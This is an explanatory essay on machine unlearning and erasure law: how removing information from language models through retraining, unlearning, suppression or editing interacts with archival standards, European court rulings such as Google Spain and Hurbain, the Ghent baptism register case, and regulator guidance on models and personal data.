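# Removing information from AI models and preserving the historical record

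## What a model holds of the past and what it means to remove it

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or part of a word. Its developer trains it on an enormous collection of documents, called the training data. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Much of the training data comes from the public web, so it includes material that people, rights holders and governments now ask developers to remove from their models.

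*Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) traces the research on such forgetting to the EU's right to erasure, which lets people demand that an organisation delete their personal data. Requests have since spread well beyond privacy. A private person may want a model to stop giving out their home address, and The New York Times may want its articles removed. A safety official may want a model to forget a scientific paper on designing new viruses, an example from *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024). Most such requests don't affect the historical record, but some concern past events, and if enough people learn about the past from chatbots, granting those requests changes what the public can readily find out.

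### What counts as a record

The dictionary of the Society of American Archivists (SAA) defines a record as information on some medium that serves "as an extension of human memory or to support accountability". Archivists broadly agree that a record belongs to some action or event and carries information about its own context. A court judgment, for example, names the court and the date and sits in a case file that shows how it came about.

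The international standard on records management, ISO 15489, calls for records to have four properties, which *The logic of archival authenticity* sets out. A record is usable if someone can find and interpret it. It has integrity if it is complete and unaltered. It is reliable if what it states is accurate. It is authentic if one can prove that it is what it purports to be, and that the person named made or sent it at the time given. A record can easily have only one of the last two properties. A genuine letter full of lies, for example, is authentic but unreliable, and historians can still learn a lot from it. Here, the historical record means the whole body of dated, attributed and checkable sources from which people establish what happened.

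Professional rules protect those properties. According to the American Historical Association's *Statement on Standards of Professional Conduct* (2023), people who "invent, alter, ignore, remove, or destroy evidence" forfeit the trust of other historians, and anyone who changes a source should note the change so that others can trace it. Under SAA's *Core Values Statement and Code of Ethics*, archivists should not alter or destroy records to conceal facts, and they should document any action that may change a record.

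Archivists and historians accept that some records will be discarded and others closed. SAA concedes that keeping most documents permanently would cost too much. The American Historical Association accepts restrictions for reasons of national security, property and privacy, which are close to the reasons people now give AI developers for removing information. The *Universal Declaration on Archives*, which UNESCO endorsed in 2011, calls for both access for everyone and respect for the rights of individuals. But archivists who close a file are supposed to document why and for how long, and a researcher who runs into the restriction at least learns that the file exists.

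### What a model has instead

In training, each document changes a great many weights by a tiny amount, and later documents change them again, with no record of which document caused which change. Bogen and colleagues write that deleting information from a model is not like deleting it from a database, because nobody can isolate one training document's contribution and remove it. Liu gives the example of the association "Biden is the US president", which a model learns from news articles, books, casual messages and blog posts. The learned association has no author or date attached, even though the statement was true for only four years. Models do memorise some passages almost word for word, but they may reproduce even these without any sign of the source.

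A model does very well on the first of the four properties of a record, because it is easier to question than any archive, but it does badly on the other three. Its wording can differ each time it answers the same question, so there is no fixed text to keep whole, and there is no creator or date to prove. On reliability, the American Historical Association (2025), in its guidance on AI in history teaching, warns that models invent references and give an air of certainty to a past that is full of gaps. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of these models across academic disciplines, notes that historians struggle to verify claims that come without sources.

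Some products narrow the gap with retrieval, in which the system looks up documents when a user asks a question and passes them to the model along with the question. The answer can then include a link and a date, so the reader can check it.

By the archivists' definition, a model is not part of the historical record, so changing one leaves the record intact. But people still ask models for information, so changing a model can affect what they learn about the past. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, about four in ten used them to search for information, and six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. These figures cover every kind of information, so the share of people who get their history this way may be smaller.

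People who get their history from chatbots have little warning when an answer is partial. *Same question, different history* (2026) describes models that credit Alexander Popov, Russia's claimant to the invention of radio, when asked in Russian but omit him when asked in English. The paper argues that users treat either answer as authoritative, however the model arrived at it. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) points out that distortion of the past often works through omission or selective emphasis. An omission is also the hardest error to catch for someone who asked the chatbot because they did not know the answer. That person will notice the difference between a model and a record only if they check.

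### Ways of making a model forget

In an invented case, a court convicted a town treasurer of fraud in 1996, and the treasurer served the sentence long ago. In 2026 the former treasurer asks the companies behind the main chatbots to stop them from mentioning the conviction.

The companies could divide the training documents into those that report the conviction (the forget set) and all the others (the retain set). Retraining means training a new model from the start on the retain set alone, so the forget set cannot have affected the new weights. Researchers often call this the gold standard, though Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call it computationally infeasible in most cases. Data filtering gets the same effect with much less computation by leaving documents out before the first training run, but it only helps with objections that the developer has heard or guessed by then.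 Unlearning changes the existing model so that it behaves as if the forget set had never been in its training data. Retraining and unlearning are both forms of removal because they aim to take the documents' influence out of the weights.

Suppression, a more modest aim, stops a model or product from stating something that the weights may still hold, for instance by filtering the output or training the model to decline. Model editing changes the weights so that the model states a different fact. In an experiment that Liu describes, researchers who wanted a model to forget Harry Potter trained it on alternative passages written by another model, such as ones in which Potter studies baking instead of magic. In the treasurer's case, an edit could make a chatbot report an uneventful retirement. A historian would call that a fabrication, which is worse than the gap left by a refusal to answer.

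Retrieval complicates all of these. A company could remove every trace of the conviction from the weights, and the chatbot would still report it if a web search found the 1996 newspaper story.

Papers on language models have used "unlearning" for nearly everything in this list. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, would keep the word for the deletion of a precisely specified set of documents. Their definition compares two models. One is the product of the unlearning procedure; the other is the product of retraining on the retain set. Training involves chance, so the same data give a slightly different model on each run, and the comparison is therefore between two probability distributions. Unlearning is exact if the distributions are identical. It is approximate if the distance between them stays within a stated tolerance. One popular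 way to measure closeness requires, for every set S of possible outcomes, that

Pr[unlearned model falls in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model falls in S] + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ mean a stricter test. With δ at zero and ε at 0.1, an outcome that turns up in 10% of retrained models must turn up in roughly 9% to 11% of unlearned ones.

Whether the model can answer questions about the deleted documents is not part of the definition, but many benchmarks measure this. A model that refuses every such question gets a perfect score on them, even though it behaves nothing like a model retrained without the documents. Yoon and colleagues would use separate names for refusals, filters and edits.

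They take several objections seriously. One is that hardly anyone can afford to retrain a frontier model just for comparison. They reply that a developer can state the best available substitute or claim something weaker than unlearning. Another is that many people who ask for forgetting really want silence, and a dependable refusal may be enough for them. They agree that silence is a legitimate aim, but insist that it is different from forgetting. That seems right, because a model that has forgotten one source of a fact may still state it from another.

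### Deleting documents and deleting a fact

Suppose the training data contain 10,000 reports of an earthquake and one newspaper has its report deleted. A model retrained without that report would still learn of the earthquake from the other 9,999. Unlearning is judged against this retrained model, so a correctly unlearned model must also be able to report the earthquake. Now suppose a private person's conviction appears on only three pages in the data. Applying the same procedure to those three pages removes the conviction from the model, because a retrained model would have no other source for it.

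*DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) is a test built around this overlap. The researchers invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them in different styles, such as an interview and a career timeline. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also covers 12 who appear in no other. When one document is designated as the forget set, the model should lose what it learned about that document's own 12 professors. It should keep what it learned about the 60 shared ones, because the other four documents still describe them, and about the 48 who are unique to those four. It should also lose the exact wording of the deleted document, even where the facts remain. Most of the nine unlearning methods tested could remove the wording, but they often failed to remove information about the 12 without damaging what the model had learned about the 60. These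 failures occurred even though the researchers knew what every document contained, and nobody has such an inventory for the web.

Deleting documents from a model's training data is least likely to remove facts that many people wrote down. A model would still hold a president's fraud conviction after many single deletions, but it might lose a town treasurer's after three. Private people and local events tend to appear in few documents, so deletion helps protect privacy but also makes local history easier to lose.

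Deleting a fact wherever it appears is a different task, and the training data do not determine how much must be removed. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. The treasurer's request raises the same question. If other pages describe the shortfall in the town's accounts or the treasurer's sudden departure, somebody has to decide whether to remove those too. If they stay, a model may reconstruct the story from them. Bogen and colleagues similarly argue that a model might still draw something very like Spiderman even if a developer removed every copyrighted image of the character from the training data, because models generalise beyond what they were trained on. Yoon and colleagues accept that there is also an opposite risk, that a retrained model lacking the evidence may produce a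 plausible but wrong answer.

The treasurer literally asked for silence from the chatbots. Deleting documents would achieve that only if there were few pages and the chatbots did not search the web.

The treasurer has a good case. The punishment ended long ago, and a chatbot may now mention the conviction to a neighbour or an employer who typed in only a name, perhaps without giving the date or saying that the sentence is over. Changing the model would leave the court file and the newspaper intact, and archivists themselves limit access to records to protect the people in them. The town also has a good case. The treasurer committed the fraud in public office, with the residents' money, and few residents will ever visit a court archive. An archivist who withheld the file would have to leave a note saying so, while a model changed on request may give no sign that anything is missing. A developer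 that grants this request will also get many more, from people with better and worse reasons, and the combined effect of granting them can't be judged from any single request. The two sides could agree to keep the file and not to attach the conviction to every mention of the name. They disagree about whether a chatbot should reveal the conviction to anyone who asks or whether people should have to look it up in the records.

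## How courts weigh erasure against archives

The former treasurer's request has close precedents. European courts have decided whether a search engine must drop a link to an old debt notice and whether a newspaper must remove a convicted man's name from its archive. They will soon decide whether a diocese must black out an entry in a baptism register. Lawyers still dispute how far erasure law applies to a model's weights, but courts worked out most of the arguments in these older settings.

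### What Article 17 requires

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, which means any information about an identifiable living person. It doesn't cover the dead, so much of history lies outside it. Under Article 17, a controller must erase a person's data on request if any one of six grounds applies:

1. The controller no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected or used them.
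2. The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis for using the data.
3. The person objects to the use of the data, and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds to continue. (An objection to direct marketing always succeeds.)
4. The controller used the data unlawfully.
5. EU or national law obliges the controller to erase them.
6. The controller collected the data while offering an online service directly to a child.

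People who want true and lawfully published information erased usually rely on the first or third ground, neither of which requires the information to be false. Under the third, once the person has objected, the controller must show compelling reasons to continue processing it.

Article 17 lists five exceptions. A controller may refuse to erase data to the extent that it needs the data for free expression and information, for a legal obligation or official task, for public health, for archiving and research, or for legal claims. Each exception covers only necessary data, so a newspaper that needs to keep an article may not need to keep every name in it.

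The exception for free expression covers processing necessary "for exercising the right of freedom of expression and information", but it includes no definition or test. Article 85 leaves the details to the member states, which must exempt journalism and academic, artistic and literary work where necessary to reconcile data protection with free expression. Protection therefore varies from country to country. Under a recital, one of the explanatory notes at the head of the regulation, news archives and press libraries should receive particular attention.

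Article 17's exception for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, and statistics applies only where erasure is likely to make the aims of that work impossible or seriously impair them. Article 89 also requires the controller to have safeguards, use as little personal data as possible, and use data that no longer identify anyone if the work can succeed with them. A historian counting fraud convictions by decade would therefore have to work without names, but one writing about the treasurer's town could hardly manage without them. The impairment condition is hard to apply to archives because removing one name seldom impairs a collection of millions of documents, while removing thousands might. Article 17 does not specify whether a controller may consider the combined effect of the requests.

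### Removing a search result but keeping the page

The best-known erasure case predates the GDPR. In early 1998 the Barcelona newspaper La Vanguardia printed two notices of an auction of property seized for social security debts. The notices named Mario Costeja González as an owner. The newspaper later put its archive online, and a Google search for his name led to the two pages. In 2010 he complained to Spain's data protection agency that the matter had ended years earlier and was no longer relevant. He wanted the newspaper to remove or change the pages, or at least hide them from search engines, and he wanted Google to stop linking to them.

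The agency rejected the complaint against the newspaper, because a government ministry had ordered the notices published to attract as many bidders as possible, but it upheld the complaint against Google. Google went to court, and the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case in *Google Spain* (2014) under the directive that preceded the GDPR.

The court treated Google as a controller in its own right, responsible for its list of results whatever the newspaper had done. A search for a name gathers scattered facts into a profile that nobody could easily have assembled before search engines, and this intrudes on privacy more than a single page in an archive does. The newspaper could also claim the legal protection for journalism, which the court thought a search engine probably couldn't. A person could therefore have a link removed even if the page was true and lawful, once the information had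 become inadequate, irrelevant or excessive with time, and did not have to prove that the link had caused harm. As a rule, the person's rights outweighed both Google's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page by searching for the name. The court made an exception for people with a role in public life, which might well cover the treasurer.

Delisting is much narrower than deletion. The page stays on the newspaper's site, and Google may still show it to someone who searches for the auction instead of the man. In archivists' terms, the document keeps its authenticity and integrity but loses some of its usability. That loss is small for a researcher who already knows about the auction, but considerable for one who has only a list of names. The second researcher may not notice the loss. When Google introduced delisting in Europe, it put the same general notice on the results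 of most searches for names, whether or not it had removed anything.

Reports about a delisting can repeat the facts that the person wanted hidden. In 2014 The New York Times disclosed that Google had delisted several of its articles for certain searches in Europe. One was a 2002 report on US regulators' case against sellers of unusable web addresses. The case ended in a settlement. Techdirt, an American technology news site, inferred that the request had come from Thomas Goolnik, one of the people the regulators had named. Google then delisted Techdirt's article about the request. Techdirt wrote about that, and Google delisted the new article too.

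Regulators have ruled differently on requests to delist coverage of earlier delistings. In 2015 the British data protection authority ordered Google to delist nine links to news stories about an earlier delisting, because the stories again connected the person's name to an old minor offence. That year Spain's agency refused Costeja González a similar order against commentary on his own case, which had by then become famous. The British decision is easier to defend for an unknown person, because without such orders any website could undo a delisting by reporting it. But these orders also make reports on Google's mistakes harder to find, so it is harder to check how well Google decides delisting requests.

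### Changing the newspaper's own archive

G., a Belgian doctor, made his request to the newspaper itself. In *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights had to decide whether Belgian judges could order a publisher to alter an accurate and lawful article in its online archive. The court, which sits in Strasbourg and is separate from the EU, applies the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life, and Article 10 protects free expression. The judgment deals with the same conflict as the GDPR but does not interpret it, because the Belgian courts had relied on the right to private life and the ordinary law of civil fault.

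On 10 November 1994 the daily Le Soir ran a short article on a series of fatal road accidents. It gave the full name of G., who had been drinking when he caused a crash that killed two people and injured three. In 2000 a court gave him a suspended two-year prison sentence. In 2006 he obtained rehabilitation, which cleared the conviction from his criminal record. In 2008 Le Soir put its archive online for free, and the article began to appear near the top of search results for his name.

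G. asked the newspaper in 2010 to remove the article or make it anonymous, saying he feared losing patients or his job. The newspaper's owner refused to remove the article and wrote to Google Belgium three times asking for delisting, but apparently got no answer. G. sued in 2012. He asked the court to order anonymisation or, if that was technically impossible, a "noindex" tag, which would keep the page out of search results. In 2013 the court ordered the publisher, Patrick Hurbain, to replace G.'s name with the letter X and pay one euro in damages. Two higher Belgian courts upheld the order, and Hurbain took the case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

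The Grand Chamber, the court's largest formation, decided by twelve votes to five that the order did not violate free expression. It set out seven criteria for requests to alter online press archives, and applied them as follows:

| Criterion | The court's assessment |
|---|---|
| Nature of the information | The article reported a crime, but one whose importance fades with time. No other outlet had covered it. |
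| Time elapsed | Sixteen years passed before the first request, and about twenty before the appeal ruling. |
| Contemporary interest | G.'s name added nothing to a debate on road safety, and the accident had no historical significance. |
| Whether the person is well known, and later conduct | G. had never been a public figure and had stayed away from the media. |
| Harm from continued availability online | Patients, colleagues and acquaintances could find the article by typing his name. |
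| Accessibility | Anyone could read the archive free of charge throughout the Belgian proceedings. |
| Impact on press freedom | The order affected only the name, and nothing showed that it had hampered Le Soir's work. |

On the fifth criterion, the judges adopted the Belgian appeal court's phrase "virtual criminal record". The state had cleared G.'s record so that he could return to ordinary life, but anyone who searched for his name online could still find the conviction. The treasurer could make the same complaint about an even older conviction. But the treasurer held public office and stole public money, which would count against the request under the first, third and fourth criteria.

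The judges wrote that press archives must, as a general rule, "remain authentic, reliable and complete", and made this integrity the "guiding principle" for any request to alter one. Courts must limit changes to what is strictly necessary and choose the least restrictive measure that meets the person's legitimate aim. A person who wants an article altered must substantiate serious harm, unlike one who asks a search engine for delisting. A publisher has to review an old article only if someone asks. Until this judgment, the court had never upheld an order that removed or changed lawful journalism in an online archive.

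The majority relied on the fact that an unaltered original survived on paper. Whether a digital original also survived is less clear. The first Belgian order covered the website and "any other database" under the publisher's control. The appeal court upheld it in full, yet reasoned as if only the website had to change. Hurbain's lawyer told the Grand Chamber that Le Soir had also replaced the name in its internal master archive. The judges declined to rule on this because Hurbain had complained only about the website. Le Soir put a note under the altered article that mentioned the court decision and offered the original to anyone who emailed, which is close to what archivists do when they close a file.

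### The objections to *Hurbain*

The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 had intervened in the case on behalf of sixteen bodies, including the publishers of The Guardian and The Times. They asked the European Court of Human Rights for a presumption that online archives stay as they are. They argued that delisting restricts expression less than anonymisation because it leaves the article whole, whereas anonymised information loses its relevance and could cease to exist. They also pointed out that nobody knows in advance which names will matter, since an unknown person may become a public figure and a recent event may give an old report new meaning.

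Judge Ranzoni and four colleagues dissented on similar grounds. They would have asked first whether there was a pressing social need to alter the article, rather than weighing two rights of equal standing. They found no such need, because G. had shown no actual damage after the article had been online for more than two years. Even with proof of serious harm, they would have limited access to the article first and altered its text only as a last resort. They also thought that the surviving paper copy made a poor general argument, since many newspapers now publish only online, and they feared that publishers would agree to weak requests to avoid the cost of a trial.

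The majority conceded that such orders could make the press more cautious, but said publishers would face them only after a specific and well-supported request. It also stressed that readers could still learn everything about the accident except who had caused it. Judge Krenc, who agreed with the majority, found it hard to see what that person's name added twenty years later, and doubted that people who search an archive by name do so for historical purposes. That doubt seems misplaced, because biographers and family historians usually start from a name.

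The dissenters have the stronger argument on milder measures. The majority wrote that a court must reject a claim if the measure requested is not the least restrictive one that would work. Yet it excused the Belgian appeal court for never comparing anonymisation with a noindex tag, reasoning that Belgian judges may rule only on what the parties ask for. As the dissenters replied, those judges could still have dismissed the claim. But Hurbain had weakened his own case by opposing the noindex tag when G. proposed it.

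The judgment allows states to order anonymisation in a case like this one but doesn't require it for every old conviction. In 2018 the same court had accepted Germany's refusal to anonymise reports on two men convicted of murdering a well-known actor. The public still had an interest in that case, and the men had contacted the press about reopening it. Italy's highest civil court prefers that newspapers update an old report or add context, and treats deletion as a last resort.

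An American court would almost certainly have refused G.'s request. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a state may punish a newspaper for publishing truthful, lawfully obtained information on a matter of public significance only if doing so serves an interest "of the highest order". California had long let rehabilitated offenders sue over reports of their old crimes, but its supreme court ended this for facts from public court records in *Gates v. Discovery Communications* (2004). Connecticut law treats people as never having been arrested once prosecutors drop the charges, but a federal appeals court held in *Martin v. Hearst* (2015) that this does not make true news reports of the arrest false. Some American newspapers, including The Boston Globe, now voluntarily consider requests to update or anonymise old crime stories.

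### The baptism register in Ghent

In *Hurbain* the majority could point to a paper original, but in a dispute now before the EU Court of Justice, the person wants the paper original itself changed. In March 2021 a Belgian man whose parents had him baptised in 1955 asked the Catholic diocese of Ghent to delete every reference to him from its files. The Pillar, a Catholic news site, reports that the diocese drew two diagonal lines across his entry in the baptism register, leaving the text legible, and noted that he had left the Church.

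He complained to Belgium's data protection authority, which ordered the diocese to erase the data in December 2023. The diocese appealed, and the Brussels Court of Appeal sent five questions to the EU court, which registered the case as C-12/25, *Bisdom Gent*. Ireland's authority had earlier accepted an added statement that a person no longer wishes to be identified as a Roman Catholic, according to *Pursuing Religion Is a Fundamental Right, but So Is Data Protection*, an article from BvD, the German association of data protection officers.

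The case was still pending when the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, reported on erasure in February 2026. The judges held a hearing in June, and Advocate General Laila Medina, an independent adviser to the court, gave her opinion on 1 October. The opinion runs to 212 numbered points (Rijo, 2026, *EU court adviser says Diocese of Ghent may have to erase...*). It doesn't bind the judges, though they often follow such advice. The Catholic news site InfoVaticana expects their judgment in 2027 (*El Tribunal de Justicia de la UE resolverá en 2027...*, 2026).

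*Conclusiones de la Abogada General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises Medina's reasoning, which follows the steps of Article 17. The register is a structured set of personal data, so the GDPR applies to it. The diocese could lawfully keep the entry without the man's consent until he objected. After that, it needs compelling legitimate grounds. Preventing a second baptism could be such a ground, since Catholics may receive the sacrament only once. But the Belgian court must check whether the entry is necessary for this and whether the Church's interest outweighs the man's. It should consider why he wants the entry erased and how a refusal would affect him. Medina accepts that a record kept by a religion someone has left can, in some circumstances, cause them emotional distress.

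If the Church loses at that point, it could still rely on the exception for archiving or historical research, which Medina reads narrowly. The archiving must serve society as a whole and rest on a legal duty to keep records, and public authorities or the general public must have some access to them. Historical research means mainly the work of academic and research bodies. If neither description fits, the diocese must make enough of the data illegible that people cannot easily identify the man, and crossing out the entry is not enough. It may keep the record that a baptism took place at a certain place and time, and it need not remove the page.

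Catholic bishops object most strongly to comparing the baptism register to a membership list. The bishops' EU commission, COMECE (2026), sees the register as a record of past events, unlike a club's list, which should drop anyone who resigns. In its September position paper, as The Pillar describes it, COMECE notes that an entry also names the parents, the godparents and the minister, who have their own interest in keeping it intact. Irish authorities may accept a baptism certificate as evidence of a birth where other records have been destroyed, and people in Cyprus use the registers to settle family claims to land.

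COMECE replied to the opinion in November. According to *Löschen aus dem Taufbuch* (fxneumann, 2026), a post on a German blog about data protection in churches, the bishops object to making emotional distress a sufficient reason to erase a truthful record of a past event, though they do not dismiss the distress itself. They argue that people could then use the same argument against many other historical records. Their warning about the principle is fair, but Medina proposes a case-by-case test in which distress is only one consideration.

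Her reading of the archiving exception could matter well beyond the Church, because many company archives, clubs and local history groups, unlike a national archive, have no legal duty to keep records. They would have to defend each entry as research or free expression, or show compelling grounds of their own. The form of erasure she describes helps historians in one way, since anyone who opens the register will see that someone has hidden a name. But if the diocese inks over an entry and no other copy exists, nobody can restore it, whereas Le Soir can restore G.'s name from the printed newspaper if he ever becomes historically important.

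## How erasure law applies to a trained model

Suppose the former treasurer writes to the developer of a chatbot, objects to its use of the 1996 conviction and demands erasure under Article 17. The developer might answer that a model consists of billions of numbers, none of them about the treasurer. The GDPR applies only to personal data, so if that were right, the request would fail at once.

### When weights count as personal data

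In September 2024 Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a common position on this point. The board replied that December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), concluding that trained models are not always anonymous. Training can leave personal data "absorbed" in the weights, in a form that looks nothing like the original text, even if the developer never meant the model to give out information about anyone. Whether a model is anonymous depends on whether somebody could get that information back out.

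A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data was used to train it, the likelihood is insignificant that anyone could extract that data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including the time and money these would take. A model that anyone can download therefore has to withstand more attacks than a model that only a company's employees can use. The developer's claim that a model is anonymous is not enough, and a successful test shows only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried.

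Few chatbots are likely to pass the tests for falling outside the GDPR. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), France's data protection authority, CNIL, considers that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, especially about public figures. Because the tests cover every individual, a model could fall under the GDPR if it reliably repeats a single home address. The information need not be true, since the EDPB also counts inaccurate personal data that a model infers from statistical patterns.

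If a developer used personal data unlawfully in training, such as without a valid legal basis, regulators can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the use of the data, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. Any order must be proportionate. The EDPB says regulators should consider the risk to individuals, the gravity of the infringement, the volume of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider that retraining could fix the problem. Erasing a whole model would destroy everything it had learned about the past along with the unlawful data, so the presence of one old conviction in the training data would hardly justify it.

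The voluntary measures the board suggests may have more effect than these orders on what models retain. Developers often rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that lets an organisation use data without consent if the use is necessary for that interest and people's rights do not outweigh it. A developer can strengthen its case by doing more than the law requires. The board's examples include pausing between collecting data and training on them, so that people can object in time, and granting erasure to people who meet none of the grounds in Article 17. The board recognises that AI can help people exercise their right of access to information. But a developer that grants too many requests still strengthens its legal position, and the readers who lose information have no part in the decision.

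### Finding one person in a model

The developer may next reply that it cannot find the treasurer in the model. OpenAI said something similar to a person who had complained to the Dutch regulator. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took over the case and closed it by agreement in May 2025. According to the commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), the person wanted a copy of all their personal data used to train any model, and later objected to such training. OpenAI explained that its training data have no index of people. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, and had not found the complainant's, but such a search would miss other mentions of the person. OpenAI promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training runs. The complainant did not write again, so the commission never had to decide whether OpenAI's response was enough.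 The settlement included no change to existing models.

Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an organisation need not keep or collect extra data solely to identify people who make requests. CNIL accepts that developers generally cannot find everything a model has memorised about one person, but it expects them to try. It says they should invite the person to supply more information, such as prompts that bring out the data, and have their own set of test prompts. If the tests are inconclusive, developers should tell the person that the model may have memorised data about them.

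A chatbot's answer can also mislead the person making the request. The model may have invented the information, or the product may have fetched it from the web or from a collection of documents that another company connected to the model. In the last case, CNIL would send the person to that other company.

Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, a survey of erasure and correction in machine learning, warn that a broad reading of Article 11 could give developers a loophole to escape such requests. But they also see a danger in searching a model for one person's data, because this can mean attacking the model, which may expose other people's data. The loophole would probably not help a developer against the treasurer, because anyone who complains about a chatbot's answer already has a prompt that produces it. It is a bigger obstacle for people who suspect that a model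 holds their data but have never seen the model output it.

### Whether a developer must retrain

Suppose the tests show that the conviction is in the weights. Juliussen, Rui and Johansen argue in *Algorithms that forget* (2023) that Article 17 entitles a person to demand full retraining, because it is the only method with a proven guarantee of erasure. CNIL agrees that retraining is the most effective method, but would let a developer refuse if the cost is disproportionate to what is at stake for the person.

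CNIL gives two examples. In the first, a public figure asks for erasure from a language model that draws on many public sources and properly informs users about what certain public figures do. Retraining would be very expensive, and the developer may in principle refuse. In the second, a claimant discovers that a model built for insurers and trained on real cases reveals the financial settlement of their claim. The developer must in principle offer a solution. The first example also includes the person's public role and the usefulness of the answers, but Grasshoff and colleagues quote it as if cost alone decided it.

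Juliussen and colleagues have the stronger argument on the wording of Article 17. None of its five exceptions mentions cost, which appears only in a separate paragraph on informing other organisations. CNIL avoids this problem by treating erasure mainly as a consequence of the right to object, and it counts the freedom to run a business among the compelling grounds that can defeat an objection. This reasoning fits the treasurer's objection, but it fits less well where the developer never had a legal basis for processing the data, because Article 17 then requires erasure without weighing such grounds. Even then, the EDPB would let a regulator consider feasibility when choosing a remedy, so a person could be entitled to erasure without the regulator ordering the developer to retrain the model.

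The treasurer's case falls between CNIL's two examples. The treasurer committed the fraud while in public office, but that was thirty years ago in one town, and the GDPR gives extra protection to data about criminal convictions. Under CNIL's approach, the developer probably wouldn't have to retrain the model but would still have to take some other step.

Where retraining is disproportionate, the likely substitute is suppression. CNIL recommends filtering the system's output, provided the developer can show that nobody can circumvent the filters. That is a demanding condition, and whether current filters meet it is a technical question. CNIL prefers general rules against giving out personal data to a blacklist of people who have complained, partly because a blacklist can help an attacker work out who is on it. But general rules could remove more from the historical record. A rule that replaces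 names could hide thousands of people who never asked for it, while a blacklist entry for the treasurer would hide only one person's conviction. CNIL confines such rules to systems that are not meant to produce personal data, but answering questions about history requires a chatbot to name people.

Retraining may also be less drastic than it sounds, since developers train new models anyway. CNIL allows them to collect requests and handle them together in a periodic retraining. They normally have one month to respond, or three in complex cases, with filters to cover the wait if the next retraining comes later than that. An earlier version of the guidance, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), told developers to consider retraining whenever it was not disproportionate. The 2026 version adds the filters and the example of a permissible refusal. It also warns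 that if unlearning methods improve, developers may have to grant requests they can refuse now.

### Copies and derived models

A corrected or retrained model replaces the old one only where the developer controls every copy. Other companies adapt models, combine them and pass them on, often without knowing who is involved beyond their direct suppliers and customers. Grasshoff and colleagues call the resulting untracked models "models in the dark". Each may still contain the treasurer's conviction, and an erasure request to one company may leave it in every other company's models.

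They distinguish the developer's duties by how it releases the model:

| How the developer offers the model | What it must do after an erasure |
|---|---|
| As a service on its own computers | Update its own model |
| As a file supplied to known companies | Inform every recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort (Article 19) |
| As a public download | Take reasonable steps to inform others who use the data, given the technology and the cost (Article 17) |

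When the developer knows who has received a model, CNIL would want it to send those recipients the updated version and, if necessary, require them by contract to use it. CNIL also considers it good practice to encourage recipients to delete earlier versions. Deleting them protects the person whose data was removed, but it would leave researchers with fewer old models to compare with the new ones.

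Grasshoff and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to reach everyone who has downloaded a public model. People have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times. An automatic update, like those for ordinary software, would help only if users accepted it, and the files are many gigabytes in size. Updating the original also might not fix a model derived from it, because the derived model's weights may reflect several other models and datasets. A treasurer who wins against the original developer could therefore find years later that a neighbour's copy still contains the conviction.

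The paper also notes that the duty to take reasonable steps after making data public applies to erasure but not to correction. Someone falsely accused in a public model's output could therefore get less help in reaching the copies than the treasurer would get with a true conviction.

### Correcting a false accusation

On 20 March the Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen of Trondheim with three sons. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it generated a false account in which he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to kill the third. In this account, the two boys' bodies were found in a pond in December 2020 and a court sentenced him to 21 years in prison. Nobody had ever accused him of any crime. The account was right about his home town and the number of his sons, and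 close on the difference between their ages, which made the rest more believable.

The complaint rests on the accuracy principle in Article 5, which requires organisations to take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate personal data without delay. Holmen had written to OpenAI and received a standard reply. He asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to fine-tune the model (train it further) so that its answers about him become accurate. He also requested a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggested a fine.

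OpenAI warns users that answers may be wrong. An EDPB taskforce on ChatGPT considered such warnings necessary but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle, according to the law firm William Fry in *AI ChatGPT and the EDPB regulatory insights from taskforce report*. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story. In *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, the German technology site heise online reports that noyb attributed this to the product's new web search. If that is right, the model may still produce the accusation when it answers without searching.

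The case has moved slowly. noyb argued that Norway should handle it because OpenAI's Irish office had no real power over the model, but by June 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority. In late November 2026 noyb still listed the complaint as pending, and the last entry in its log was dated 30 June 2025. An earlier noyb complaint, about a wrong date of birth, went to one of the commission's complaint-handling units in January 2025 and was also listed as pending that December. OpenAI had said in that dispute that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts.

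The treasurer and Holmen both object to a chatbot's answers about a crime, but only the treasurer's request would remove something the sources support. No court file or newspaper records a conviction for Holmen, so deleting that claim would make the answers more faithful to the historical record. Historians and privacy campaigners ought to be able to agree on his case.

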